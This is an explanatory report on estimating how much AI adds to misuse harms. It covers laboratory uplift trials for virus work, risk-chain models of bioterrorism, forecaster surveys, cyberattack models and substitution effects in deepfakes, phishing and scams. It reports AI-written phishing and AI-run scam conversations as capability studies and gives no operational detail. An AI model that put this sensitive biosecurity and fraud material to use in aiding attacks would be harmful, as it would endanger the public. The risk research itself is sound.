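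In the original analysis, 60 people in the AI arm requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded, but this doesn't necessarily mean that most people failed at the laboratory bench, because many had ordered several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

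| Stage reached by the AI arm | People |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials, 31 worked from a plan that could not have succeeded, and 17 had a workable plan but did not complete the task. So only 29 people could have succeeded at the hands-on part, and 12 of them (41 percent) did. That is about twice the rate based on the original count.

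Rodriguez and colleagues say the hands-on success rate "could be as high as" 41 percent. Their caution is justified because the people who found a workable plan despite poor advice may also have been the most capable in the laboratory. The confidence interval is also wide, roughly 25 to 60 percent, because there were only 29 people.

By a rough calculation, better advice might have raised the number of successes in the AI arm from 12 to about 25. This assumes that all 60 people who requested materials would have worked from a good plan and that 41 percent of them would have succeeded. The AI arm's success rate would then have been 32 percent, compared with 18 percent in the control arm, a ratio of about 1.75. That ratio is probably too high, for the same reason that the 41 percent may be, and it covers only one of the three core tasks.

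A bad plan does not prove that a chatbot gave bad advice, since people can ignore good advice or leave out information the chatbot needs. But the researchers also read the conversations and found that the models were often wrong. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem. In their study, people with AI requested materials sooner but did not request the right ones more often. During the design of the Los Alamos pilot, a version of ChatGPT that handled video and sound as well as text often told volunteers to press red buttons on machines that had none.

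The notebook count covers only the AI arm, so it can't show whether the chatbots' advice was worse than what people found with a search engine. In the control arm, 14 people succeeded at the same task, so at least that many found a workable plan without AI.

Still, the strongest signs of help in the reanalysis were in growing cells, which depends much more on practice than choosing the pieces of DNA, a task that was done on a screen and went badly. These results count against the simplest explanation of the evidence, that AI is good at work on a screen but poor at helping with work at a bench.

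In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) say that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while diagnosing an undocumented problem takes years of experience. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical subjects in 2022, and that high-school students compete in genetic engineering.

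These examples show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most students have teachers and a laboratory that someone else has set up. A lone attacker might have neither. Active Site's control arm is better evidence because its members had to teach themselves. More than half learned to grow cells within eight weeks, although many people had expected this to be hard without a mentor. But fewer than 7 percent completed the core sequence, even with a fully equipped laboratory, so learning one basic skill is much easier than combining several.

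Both obstacles were probably real in 2025. The reanalysis suggests that bad plans stopped more people than poor technique in assembling DNA, but more than half of those with a workable plan still failed. A future trial could separate the two explanations by giving some beginners a correct written plan and no chatbot. If most of them still failed, better advice alone would not be enough.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 avoid several of the 2025 models' serious mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The trial's estimate for assembling DNA is therefore probably too low for current models. It is unclear by how much, because testing a model's advice doesn't show how many beginners would follow it successfully. Hong and colleagues warn against using their own results as a worst case.

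### Whether uplift to experts matters more

Everyone in Active Site's trial was a beginner, but experts may be more dangerous to help because they can ask more precise questions, notice wrong answers and act on good ones. If AI raised a skilled team's chance of success from 20 to 30 percent, it would multiply that chance by only 1.5 but add 10 percentage points. If it tripled a beginner's chance from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, it would add 0.2 points. Which effect adds more harm overall also depends on how many people of each kind would attempt an attack.

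Even among beginners, a person's own ability seems to matter about as much as access to AI. In Active Site's trial, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test had 1.9 times the odds of growing cells successfully. Access to AI multiplied the odds by 1.8.

The argument for focusing on beginners is that experts need less help. Anthropic writes in the Mythos Preview card that experts can already work out credible routes to catastrophic harm, so AI may mostly make them faster. Several experts who tried to get dangerous help from that model concluded that it helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this impression could be misleading, because people find it harder to notice mistakes outside their own field.

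The trials do not yet show how much AI helps experts. OpenAI's 2024 study found a larger gain for biologists than for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's virology trials tested trained biologists only on written tasks. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials in which AI helps teams of experts with new designs, though it expects these trials to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, there is no standard protocol to score new research against, and the work itself could be dangerous.

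Some recent system cards describe tests with people but no control group. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in the second half of 2026, Anthropic asked experts to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Anthropic calls these ratings "uplift", but they are the experts' opinions of the model's usefulness and do not measure what the same people could have done without it.

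Anthropic also paired five biologists with specialists in using AI and asked them to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Two of the five teams included an expert in plant diseases. Those two scored slightly higher on average, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best team without an expert also outscored one of the teams with an expert. This suggests that AI can largely make up for a missing speciality, at least on paper. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team tried it without AI.

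*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's findings on chemical and biological (CB) risk, agreed that the model probably could not replace the rare expertise needed for a new kind of weapon. But it objected that this judgement might depend on fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) highlights tests of the OpenAI model's predictions, its ability to invent methods and its work in a simulated laboratory, as well as an exercise with two pandemic experts. None of these compares people with and without AI.

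The companies' own assessments have become more worrying in the meantime. Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* says that Claude Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor capabilities available nowhere else. These judgements may well be right, because the models have improved greatly since Active Site's trial, which tested those of mid-2025. But nobody has published a laboratory trial of comparable size with newer models.

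## From trial results to expected harm

A laboratory trial measures how AI changes one part of an attack, so its result is still a long way from an estimate of deaths. Analysts bridge the gap with a risk chain, a model that splits a harm into successive steps and gives each step its own probability. In its simplest form,

expected harm per year = people who want to cause it × share who try in a year × chance of passing every step × harm if they succeed

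Analysts run the chain once with AI and once under the baseline, and the difference is the marginal risk.

Uplift trials can supply only some of these numbers. Active Site's trial helps estimate success at the laboratory steps, and trials of written attack plans give a rougher indication of success at planning. No trial can measure how many people want to start an epidemic, how many of them would try, or how many others the disease would kill. Even for the laboratory steps, the ratio between the two arms' success rates probably applies to real attackers better than the rates themselves do, because Active Site gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory.

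### A chain of five steps

Suppose 10,000 people want to carry out a certain kind of attack and 1 percent of them try each year. The attack has five steps, an attacker has a 30 percent chance of passing each one, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. The chance of passing all five is 0.3⁵, or 0.243 percent. The 100 attempts a year therefore produce about one success every four years, or 243 expected deaths a year.

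Now suppose AI multiplies the chance of passing a step by 1.4, which is close to the pooled estimate from Active Site's trial.

| Steps AI helps with | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Added deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.243% | 0.340% | 1.4 | 97 |
| All five | 0.243% | 1.307% | 5.4 | 1,064 |
| Four, and the fifth has a 30% chance | 0.243% | 0.934% | 3.8 | 690 |
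| Four, and the fifth has a 1% chance | 0.008% | 0.031% | 3.8 | 23 |

Modest effects at each step can multiply into a large one, since 1.4⁵ is about 5.4. The last two rows show what happens when AI cannot help with one step. Making that step thirty times less likely to succeed cuts the added deaths from 690 to 23 but leaves the risk ratio at 3.8, because the step's probability is a factor in the success rates both with and without AI and cancels when one is divided by the other. The added deaths would rise again if that step became easier.

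The uncertainty also multiplies across steps. The pooled estimate had a range of 0.74 to 2.62, so if AI's true effect were the same at all five steps, the ratio for the whole attack could be anywhere from 0.2 to 123.

### When one person is good at everything

These calculations treat the steps as independent, so that passing one makes an attacker no more likely to pass the next. Active Site's own results show that this assumption can be very wrong. In the control arm, 55 percent of people grew cells, 18 percent assembled DNA and 12 percent produced the harmless virus. If success at each task had been independent, about 1.2 percent of the arm, or one person, would have managed all three, but five people did. The numbers are small, but the obvious explanation is that people who are good at one laboratory task tend to be good at others.

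This matters for uplift as well as for the baseline. Suppose the average chance at each of the five steps is still 30 percent, but a fifth of attackers are skilled and have a 90 percent chance at each step, while the rest have a 15 percent chance. Now 11.8 percent of attempts succeed instead of 0.243 percent, and the skilled attackers account for nearly all the successes. If AI multiplied the unskilled attackers' chances by 1.4 at every step and did nothing for the skilled ones, the average chance per step would rise to 34.8 percent. An analyst who assumed the steps were independent would conclude that AI had doubled the number of successful attacks, when it had increased them by about 0.2 percent.

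One remedy is to estimate the chance of passing each step among people who have passed the previous ones. Another is to model different kinds of attacker separately. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) did this in *Who Should We Fear More*, using a simple risk-chain model of biological attacks. They assumed that powerful actors are rare, weak ones are far more common, and more power means a better chance at every step. With many steps, the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor. As the number of steps falls, a weak actor can quickly become more likely.

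For example, suppose 1,000 experts each have an 80 percent chance of completing each step of an attack, and a million novices each have a 10 percent chance. If everyone tried a five-step attack, about 328 experts and 10 novices would succeed. If the attack had only two steps, 640 experts and 10,000 novices would succeed. An AI system that completely took over a few steps could therefore change which group is most dangerous, as well as the total danger. Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors most.

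### A model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, builds on this approach to ask what a striking trial result would mean for the public. The model covers only cases in which up to five people, acting without a state or terrorist organisation, engineer a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

In the main scenario, a trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. AI also helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges considers satisfactory. The arrows below show what Righetti changes in this scenario, before any new safeguards.

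| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | Education and wealth statistics |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% | Judgement; trials could help |
| Could then overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% | Records of other plots, and judgement; trials could help |
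| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 | A few past cases, analogies and judgement |
| Chance that an attack causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Mostly private discussions with experts |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Natural epidemics |

Only the rise from 1 to 11 percent comes directly from the imagined laboratory trial. The other changes are Righetti's assumptions about what would accompany that rise. The percentages for practical obstacles already allow for the fact that someone who succeeds at one step is more likely to succeed at the others. Reviewers of a draft pointed out that a novice who can make a virus is probably also unusually competent at everything else, so Righetti raised the novices' figures.

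The model estimates the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15 percent without the new AI (90 percent range 0.02 to 1.4 percent) and 1.05 percent with it (0.15 to 12.75 percent). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These estimates are medians across many simulations, so multiplying the inputs doesn't reproduce them. For instance, 0.15 percent of 2.5 million is 3,750, not 2,000. The mean is the right figure for an expected value, and it is higher than the median when a few simulations produce very large death tolls.

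Multiplying the central figures in the table gives similar probabilities, 0.16 percent without AI and 1.14 percent with it. If AI changed only what people could do, the risk would reach 0.69 percent. The other 0.45 percentage points, almost half of the increase, come from the assumption that people without a doctorate would become twice as likely to try. The doubling is a guess that no uplift trial can check, but it is plausible. Righetti argues that someone who expects a project to take a year and have a 1 percent chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects it to take three months and have a 20 percent chance.

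The same arithmetic shows how much the existing evidence matters for total risk. If AI made everyone without a biology doctorate 1.4 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and changed nothing else, the yearly risk would rise from 0.16 to about 0.18 percent, because people with doctorates account for three-quarters of the baseline. If AI helped people with doctorates by the same factor too, the yearly risk would rise 1.4-fold. This is a strong reason to run laboratory trials with experts.

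In a further scenario, AI also helps people identify more dangerous viruses, an effect that trials of laboratory skill would not detect. Righetti raises the assumed chance of an epidemic from 20 to 30 percent and the assumed deaths from 2.5 million to 10 million. The yearly probability rises only slightly, to 1.3 percent, but expected deaths reach 52,000.

### Too few attacks to set a baseline

Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires because thousands of them happen. Nobody has yet deliberately caused an epidemic of the kind Righetti models, and that record is consistent with very different levels of risk. If the yearly risk were 0.3 percent, the chance of seeing no attack in 50 years would be 86 percent. If it were 1.5 percent, the chance would still be 47 percent. A fivefold rise in risk could therefore easily go unnoticed for decades.

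Analysts can count attempts instead, but those are rare too. Righetti cites a database with 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and treats about two cases in 30 years as comparable to an attempt to cause an epidemic. With only two cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one every 125 years to one every four years.

The public record may also miss most attempts. The United States has had about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it, over 30 times the rate of known incidents. Terrorism also comes in waves, so a quiet period may be a poor basis for predicting the next decade.

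The remaining option is to estimate the rate of epidemic terrorism from other crimes. Righetti compares it with mass shootings, suicides by pilots and attempts to assassinate US presidents. The publicly listed assassination attempts suggest about 0.1 attempts per million people a year, ten times the rate based on the biological cases. A tenfold error in this rate would change the baseline and the marginal risk tenfold, but not the risk ratio. Analysts can therefore have a fairly good estimate of how much AI multiplies a risk but little idea how many deaths it adds.

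### What forecasters expect

When existing records can't supply the probabilities, researchers ask people to estimate them. The largest such exercise on AI and biological weapons is the 2025 study summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028.

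The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent when they assumed that AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The difference is 1.2 percentage points, or at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. The risk ratio is 5, so by the epidemiologists' formula, 80 percent of the risk would be attributable to that advance.

Interpreting that 80 percent requires some care. The 0.3 percent was the experts' ordinary forecast for 2028, which already allowed for some AI progress, so it isn't a baseline without AI. The 1.5 percent was a forecast conditional on a test result, which could change the experts' views about more than the model that achieved it. For example, they might take it as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in general.

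Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey of 77 forecasters and experts. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 percent, even though the survey's definition also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. This suggests that people may overstate how much a future advance will alarm them, although the samples were different and some people may not have known about o3's result.

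The medians also don't show how widely respondents disagreed. In the later survey, a quarter of respondents put the yearly risk at 0.005 percent or lower and a quarter put it at 1 percent or higher, a 200-fold gap. According to Righetti, estimates in the 2025 study of how often people could make a virus spanned several orders of magnitude. Answers on whether anyone could already know of a design capable of causing an epidemic fell into two opposing clusters.

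Superforecasters predicted the results of Active Site's trial much more accurately than virologists did. The median virologist predicted that 30 percent of beginners would complete the core tasks without AI and 40 percent with it. Superforecasters predicted 8 and 16 percent, and fewer than 7 percent in either arm succeeded. Both groups of forecasters were small, and forecasting a trial is different from forecasting an epidemic. Still, the result is a reason not to defer to specialists on every step in the chain.

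Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the range of estimates narrowed. The respondents had also seen each other's forecasts, so some of the agreement may have come from conformity rather than evidence.

Parry and colleagues then asked what a more alarming trial would imply, one in which 25 percent of beginners succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. The median outbreak risk would rise from 0.3 percent to 0.7 percent, so a fivefold uplift would roughly double the risk. Righetti's central figures give almost the same result. Total risk would double if people without biology doctorates, and no one else, became five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory. The agreement is encouraging, but the two estimates aren't independent,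 because Righetti had drawn on the institute's earlier survey.

Eleven reviewers also filled in Righetti's model themselves. For the main scenario, the six subject experts' median yearly risk rose from 0.2 to 0.6 percent. Their median for expected deaths rose by 2,000 a year, from 5,000 to 7,000, compared with Righetti's increase of 12,000. Some reviewers gave 90 percent ranges that did not overlap. The reviewers had read Righetti's draft before answering, which probably pulled their estimates closer to the draft's.

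Forecasters can also use a chain to compare remedies. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common, so a baseline is easier to set. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks, from fraudulent emails by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the financial damage. To estimate the chance of success, they split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. They asked for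 the probability of each step given success at the previous one, which partly deals with the problem of linked steps.

The baselines come from case studies and from police and industry data, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. To estimate how AI changes them, Murray and colleagues used scores on two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts looked at increasingly difficult tasks from these tests and estimated how each input would change if AI could solve them. They gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their answers and estimated again. Each scenario required 50 estimates per expert in each round, so the experts covered only one, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make estimates for all nine scenarios while playing five invented experts.

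The best AI available in late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. It increased the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage, and it did not consistently help either amateurs or professionals more. But the researchers had chosen only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so this result is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general. They also assumed that every attacker would use AI fully and without safeguards, which probably overstates the effect at any given date. On the other hand, much more capable models have come out since.

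Estimates varied widely even for the scenario that both human experts and AI-simulated experts assessed. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These inputs are multiplied together, so halving three of them reduces the total to an eighth. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total losses could be more than ten times that of the simulated experts. A few very high human estimates also pulled the average above the middle half of results.

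Some inputs had more basic flaws. Neither set of tests covers deceiving people, though several of the attacks depend on it. One human expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was only a third of it. Murray and colleagues do not recommend using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

### Are the numbers falsely precise?

A figure such as 1.05 percent looks like a measurement, even if several of its inputs are guesses. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that research on the subject was new, often speculative, and limited in its methods and transparency. An estimate produced by multiplying speculative inputs is still speculative. Righetti also acknowledges that experts can reach vastly different conclusions from similar models, citing Matthew Bunn's and John Mueller's contrasting estimates of nuclear terrorism. An analyst who wants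 a high or low answer can usually get one by adjusting an input nobody can check.

The usual reply is that an official who calls a risk acceptable has already judged how likely and how severe the harm is, even without stating numbers. Writing the numbers down at least lets others see which one they dispute. In Righetti's model, for instance, a critic could accept every laboratory figure and reject only the assumption that more people would try.

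The reply is right, but a decision implies only a range for the added risk, not a precise estimate. Suppose a safeguard would cost $1 billion a year and remove all the risk that AI adds. Righetti values a life at about $8.75 million, so an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would cost about $22 trillion. The safeguard is then worth its cost if AI adds more than about 0.005 percentage points, or one chance in 22,000, to the yearly risk of such an epidemic. Someone who rejects it as too expensive is implicitly judging that the added risk is lower, even if they have never written down a probability.

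This safeguard would be justified whether the added risk is 0.4 or 0.9 points, because both are far above the threshold. If a measure cost $100 billion a year, the threshold would be about 0.46 points. Righetti's estimate of a 0.9-point increase would then justify the measure, but the six experts' estimate of 0.4 points would not. The uncertainty around either estimate is far wider than the gap between them.

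## When AI replaces another method

Substitution is the use of AI for a harmful act that someone would otherwise have carried out in another way. Because of substitution, a safeguard that stops criminals from using AI prevents less harm than they were doing with it, since some of them will continue with other methods.

Suppose criminals complete 1,000 frauds with the help of AI in a year. Without AI, they would have attempted 700 of these by other means, and 80 percent of those attempts would have succeeded. So 560 of the frauds would have happened anyway, and the other 440 are attributable to AI. In general

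attributable share of AI-assisted frauds = 1 − (share attempted anyway × share of those that would have succeeded)

The 80 percent figure covers only frauds that worked, whose victims have already fallen for something similar, so it can be high even though most scam attempts fail. It corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.25 (1 ÷ 1.25 = 80 percent). If criminals would have attempted every fraud anyway, the formula reduces to the epidemiologists' (RR − 1)/RR.

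The table shows how many of the 1,000 frauds are attributable to AI under other assumptions.

| Attempted anyway | 50% would have succeeded | 80% would have succeeded | 100% would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 850 | 760 | 700 |
| 70% | 650 | 440 | 300 |
| 90% | 550 | 280 | 100 |

Because the formula multiplies the two shares, a 10 percent relative change in either has the same effect. In percentage points, the share attempted anyway matters slightly more in this example. Raising it from 70 to 80 percent cuts the attributable frauds by 80, while raising the success share from 80 to 90 percent cuts them by 70. The share attempted anyway matters much more in practice because it is so uncertain. Researchers can test how well a scam works with and without AI, but they can't run a trial to find out whether a gang would have attempted it if AI had never been invented.

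The 560 frauds might have had different victims, since a gang working by hand would call different people. They might also have been less profitable, in which case AI's share of the money stolen would be higher than 44 percent.

### Seventy-eight uses of AI in elections

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan use substitution to argue that AI added little to political misinformation in 2024. They reviewed all 78 uses of AI that the magazine WIRED had recorded in that year's elections worldwide and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Venezuelan journalists, for instance, used AI presenters to avoid government retribution.

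For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, by hiring a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate was more than a few hundred dollars. One of their examples is a phone call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to ask people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Everyone heard the same recording, so a human impersonator could have made it.

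These are the authors' own estimates, but they are believable. They show that substitution was possible, though not that it would have happened. Whoever arranged the Biden call would have needed an impersonator willing to do it and keep quiet afterwards. Someone who makes a fake image in a minute, on impulse, might not spend $300 and several days on the same idea.

Better evidence comes from what people did without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or mislabelled footage, outnumbered AI fakes by seven to one in the 2024 US election. Many people were clearly willing to make fakes without AI, though they may not have been the same people who used it.

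A small cost per item also matters when someone wants many items. Suppose a propagandist has $3,000. At $300 each, that buys 10 fake videos. If AI cuts the cost to $3, it buys 1,000. Anyone could have made any one of these videos without AI for a few hundred dollars, but 990 of them exist only because of AI. The extra 990 do harm only if people watch them. WIRED's list is a poor place to look for such mass production because journalists tend to notice single striking fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the list may be missing many entries.

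They also leave scams out of their argument, noting that a more sophisticated video could be more convincing in a scam. Four entries on the list were financial scams that used fake videos of politicians.

### Phishing emails: quality and cost

AI can increase fraud by making each attempt more convincing or cheaper. Researchers can study these effects separately with phishing, because they can send people harmless versions of the emails and count the clicks.

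In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 101 volunteers to four groups. The volunteers expected marketing emails and didn't know the researchers were tracking their clicks.

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
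| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

In an earlier experiment, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), emails written by GPT got 30 to 44 percent of people to click, while emails that followed an expert method got 69 to 79 percent. The later 2024 experiment therefore seemed to show that AI had caught up, but with about 25 people in each group, its result is consistent with AI being up to 28 percentage points better or worse than the experts. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person.

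How many clicks AI added depends on what it replaced. It added none for a criminal who would otherwise have sent the experts' email, but it accounted for almost four-fifths of the clicks for one who would have sent the spam. The difference in cost is much clearer. A person took about 34 minutes to research a target and write the email, while the AI did both for about four cents.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing emails on 7,741 staff of a German university as part of the university's security training. Generic emails did about equally well whether a person wrote them (4.1 percent clicked) or an AI did (3.7 percent). When an AI looked people up online and tailored the email to each of them, 10.0 percent clicked. When a senior researcher did the same by hand for 100 people, spending seven minutes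 on each, 24.2 percent clicked.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. That estimate is probably too high, because most of the generic emails went to staff the researchers had found nothing about online. Among small groups of staff with public information online, 3.3 to 7.6 percent clicked on a generic email. The average across these groups is about 5.9 percent, so the gain from personalisation was closer to 1.7-fold.

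The AI sent 3,310 tailored emails and got 330 clicks. How many of those clicks it added depends on what the attacker would have done instead:

| Without AI, the attacker would have | Clicks without AI | Clicks added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored all 3,310 emails by hand | 801 | −471 |
| Sent all 3,310 people a generic email | 195 | 135 |
| Tailored 100 emails by hand and stopped | 24 | 306 |
| Done nothing | 0 | 330 |

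The first row is unrealistic, because it would take one person almost ten weeks of full-time work. The AI emails cost about three cents each. So an AI that writes worse emails than a skilled person can still add a lot of phishing, because hardly anyone would pay a skilled person to write thousands of them. The table counts clicks, though, rather than thefts.

The gap in quality may also be closing. Czybik and colleagues used small models that an attacker could run privately, and they expect better models to do better. Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* reports that in 2023 AI fooled fewer people than human specialists who write simulated attacks (2.9 against 4.2 percent). By March 2025 it fooled more (2.78 against 2.25 percent). These are a security company's own figures, so I trust the direction more than the exact size of the lead.

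### Scams that AI runs by itself

Many scams require a conversation, which until recently only a person could hold. For *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a scam call. The best AI voices did about as well as human callers. When a cloned voice posed as a sister in distress, 36 percent of people said they would or might comply, though people may behave differently on a real call.

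The research summary *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* concludes that the main danger today is cheap automation, not unusual powers of persuasion. It reports that a human caller on American wages would lose $27 an hour, while three of the AI voices would earn $1 to $3. But phone scams run by people are common, and the gangs behind them don't pay American wages, so these figures don't show that nobody would make the calls without AI, or that almost all the harm from AI calls is additional.

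*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI with people at the slow trust-building used in romance scams. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. Each partner then asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 percent of them and the human partners 18 percent. The human partners had only six hours of training, so an experienced scammer would probably have done better.

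In November 2026, Squire (*I Do Intend to Deliver*) had ten models play a seller who offers a free item and asks the buyer to pay for delivery in advance. In each conversation, the same model also played the buyer. Of 1,200 conversations, 61 percent ended in a payment, and the computing cost about 2.5 cents per payment. Simulated buyers are a poor guide to how often people would pay. But even if real buyers paid a hundred times less often, the computing would cost the scammer only about $2.50 per payment.

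AI's advice seems easier to replace than its labour, because a criminal can use a search engine to look up how a scam works but not to talk to a thousand victims. The UK's AI Security Institute ran more than 20,000 tests of 14 text-based models on fraud tasks, partly to see whether they gathered information better than a basic web search. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that the models gave little practical assistance, although open-weight models without safeguards posed a higher risk.

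### Why the share of AI-written spam says little

The security company Barracuda worked with university researchers to estimate what share of malicious emails AI writes. They trained software to recognise AI-written text and checked it on emails from before ChatGPT's release, which people had almost certainly written. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) estimates that in April 2025 AI wrote 51 percent of spam and 14 percent of the emails used in business email compromise, in which criminals typically ask a senior employee to transfer money.

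The 51 percent is an AI-involved share, and it could be the same whether every AI-written email replaced one written by a person or none did. Suppose spammers used to send 100 emails a day, all written by people. If they now send 49 written by people and 51 by AI, AI writes 51 percent of the spam and the total hasn't changed. If they still send 100 written by people and have added 104 by AI, AI also writes about 51 percent, but the total has roughly doubled.

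The emails' content suggests a good deal of substitution. Barracuda found that AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than the others, but conveyed no more urgency. Attackers seemed to be using AI to polish their English and try different wordings, while keeping the same tactics. The new wordings could still add harm if they get past more filters. To measure the added harm, researchers would need to know how many emails arrived and how many people lost money, before and after attackers started using AI.

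### What offenders do when something stops them

Criminologists have long studied a similar problem called displacement, in which offenders who can't commit a crime one way switch to another place, time, target, method or type of crime.

Criminologists usually measure displacement by counting crimes near a protected area. Suppose police install cameras in a district, and burglaries there fall from 100 a year to 60. In the surrounding streets, burglaries rise from 50 to 60. Burglaries don't change in a similar area further away, so a general trend is an unlikely explanation. The district has 40 fewer burglaries and the surrounding streets have 10 more, so a quarter of the reduction was displaced. Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson's "weighted displacement quotient", published in 2003, is a version of this calculation that adjusts for changes in the distant area.

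Displacement is usually partial. In 2009 Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention, which contained 574 observations. They found displacement in 26 percent of the observations, and in 27 percent crime also fell in places or categories that the measure didn't target. Where they could compare the sizes, displacement tended to be smaller than the reduction in crime. The 26 percent is a share of observations, not of crimes, so it can't go into the substitution formula. Researchers can also miss offenders who move further away or take up a different crime.

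A 1989 study of West Germany by Pat Mayhew, Ronald Clarke and David Elliott is closer to the question about AI because it concerns a change of target. In 1980 the police began fining motorcyclists on the spot for riding without a helmet, so anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse, without a helmet, was likely to be stopped. Motorcycle thefts fell from about 153,000 that year to about 54,000 in 1986, while car thefts rose by only about 6,000. Most of the motorcycle thieves apparently didn't start stealing cars, even though cars were easy to find.

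This suggests that if AI disappeared, many people who use it for fraud would not go back to doing the work by hand. Casual fraudsters would be the most likely to stop. Blocking only one company's model would probably shift far more of the fraud to other models, since switching to a rival's chatbot is much easier than learning to steal a car. Organised gangs also have more reason to keep going than an impulsive thief, because they have staff and offices to pay for.

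Removing AI now is also different from never having had it. Suppose a gang used its profits from AI scams to hire 50 more people. If a ban then cut off the gang's access to AI, those people could carry on by hand, so the ban would prevent less fraud than AI had added.

### Estimating the substitution rate

One approach is to ask offenders. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside romance-scam operations, mostly in South-East Asian compounds and mostly as victims of trafficking. All 34 of those they asked about AI had used ChatGPT in their daily work to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. These operations already had scripts and large workforces, so they would probably have attempted many of the same scams without AI. But a gang with no Spanish speakers could hardly have courted victims in Spanish without AI translation.

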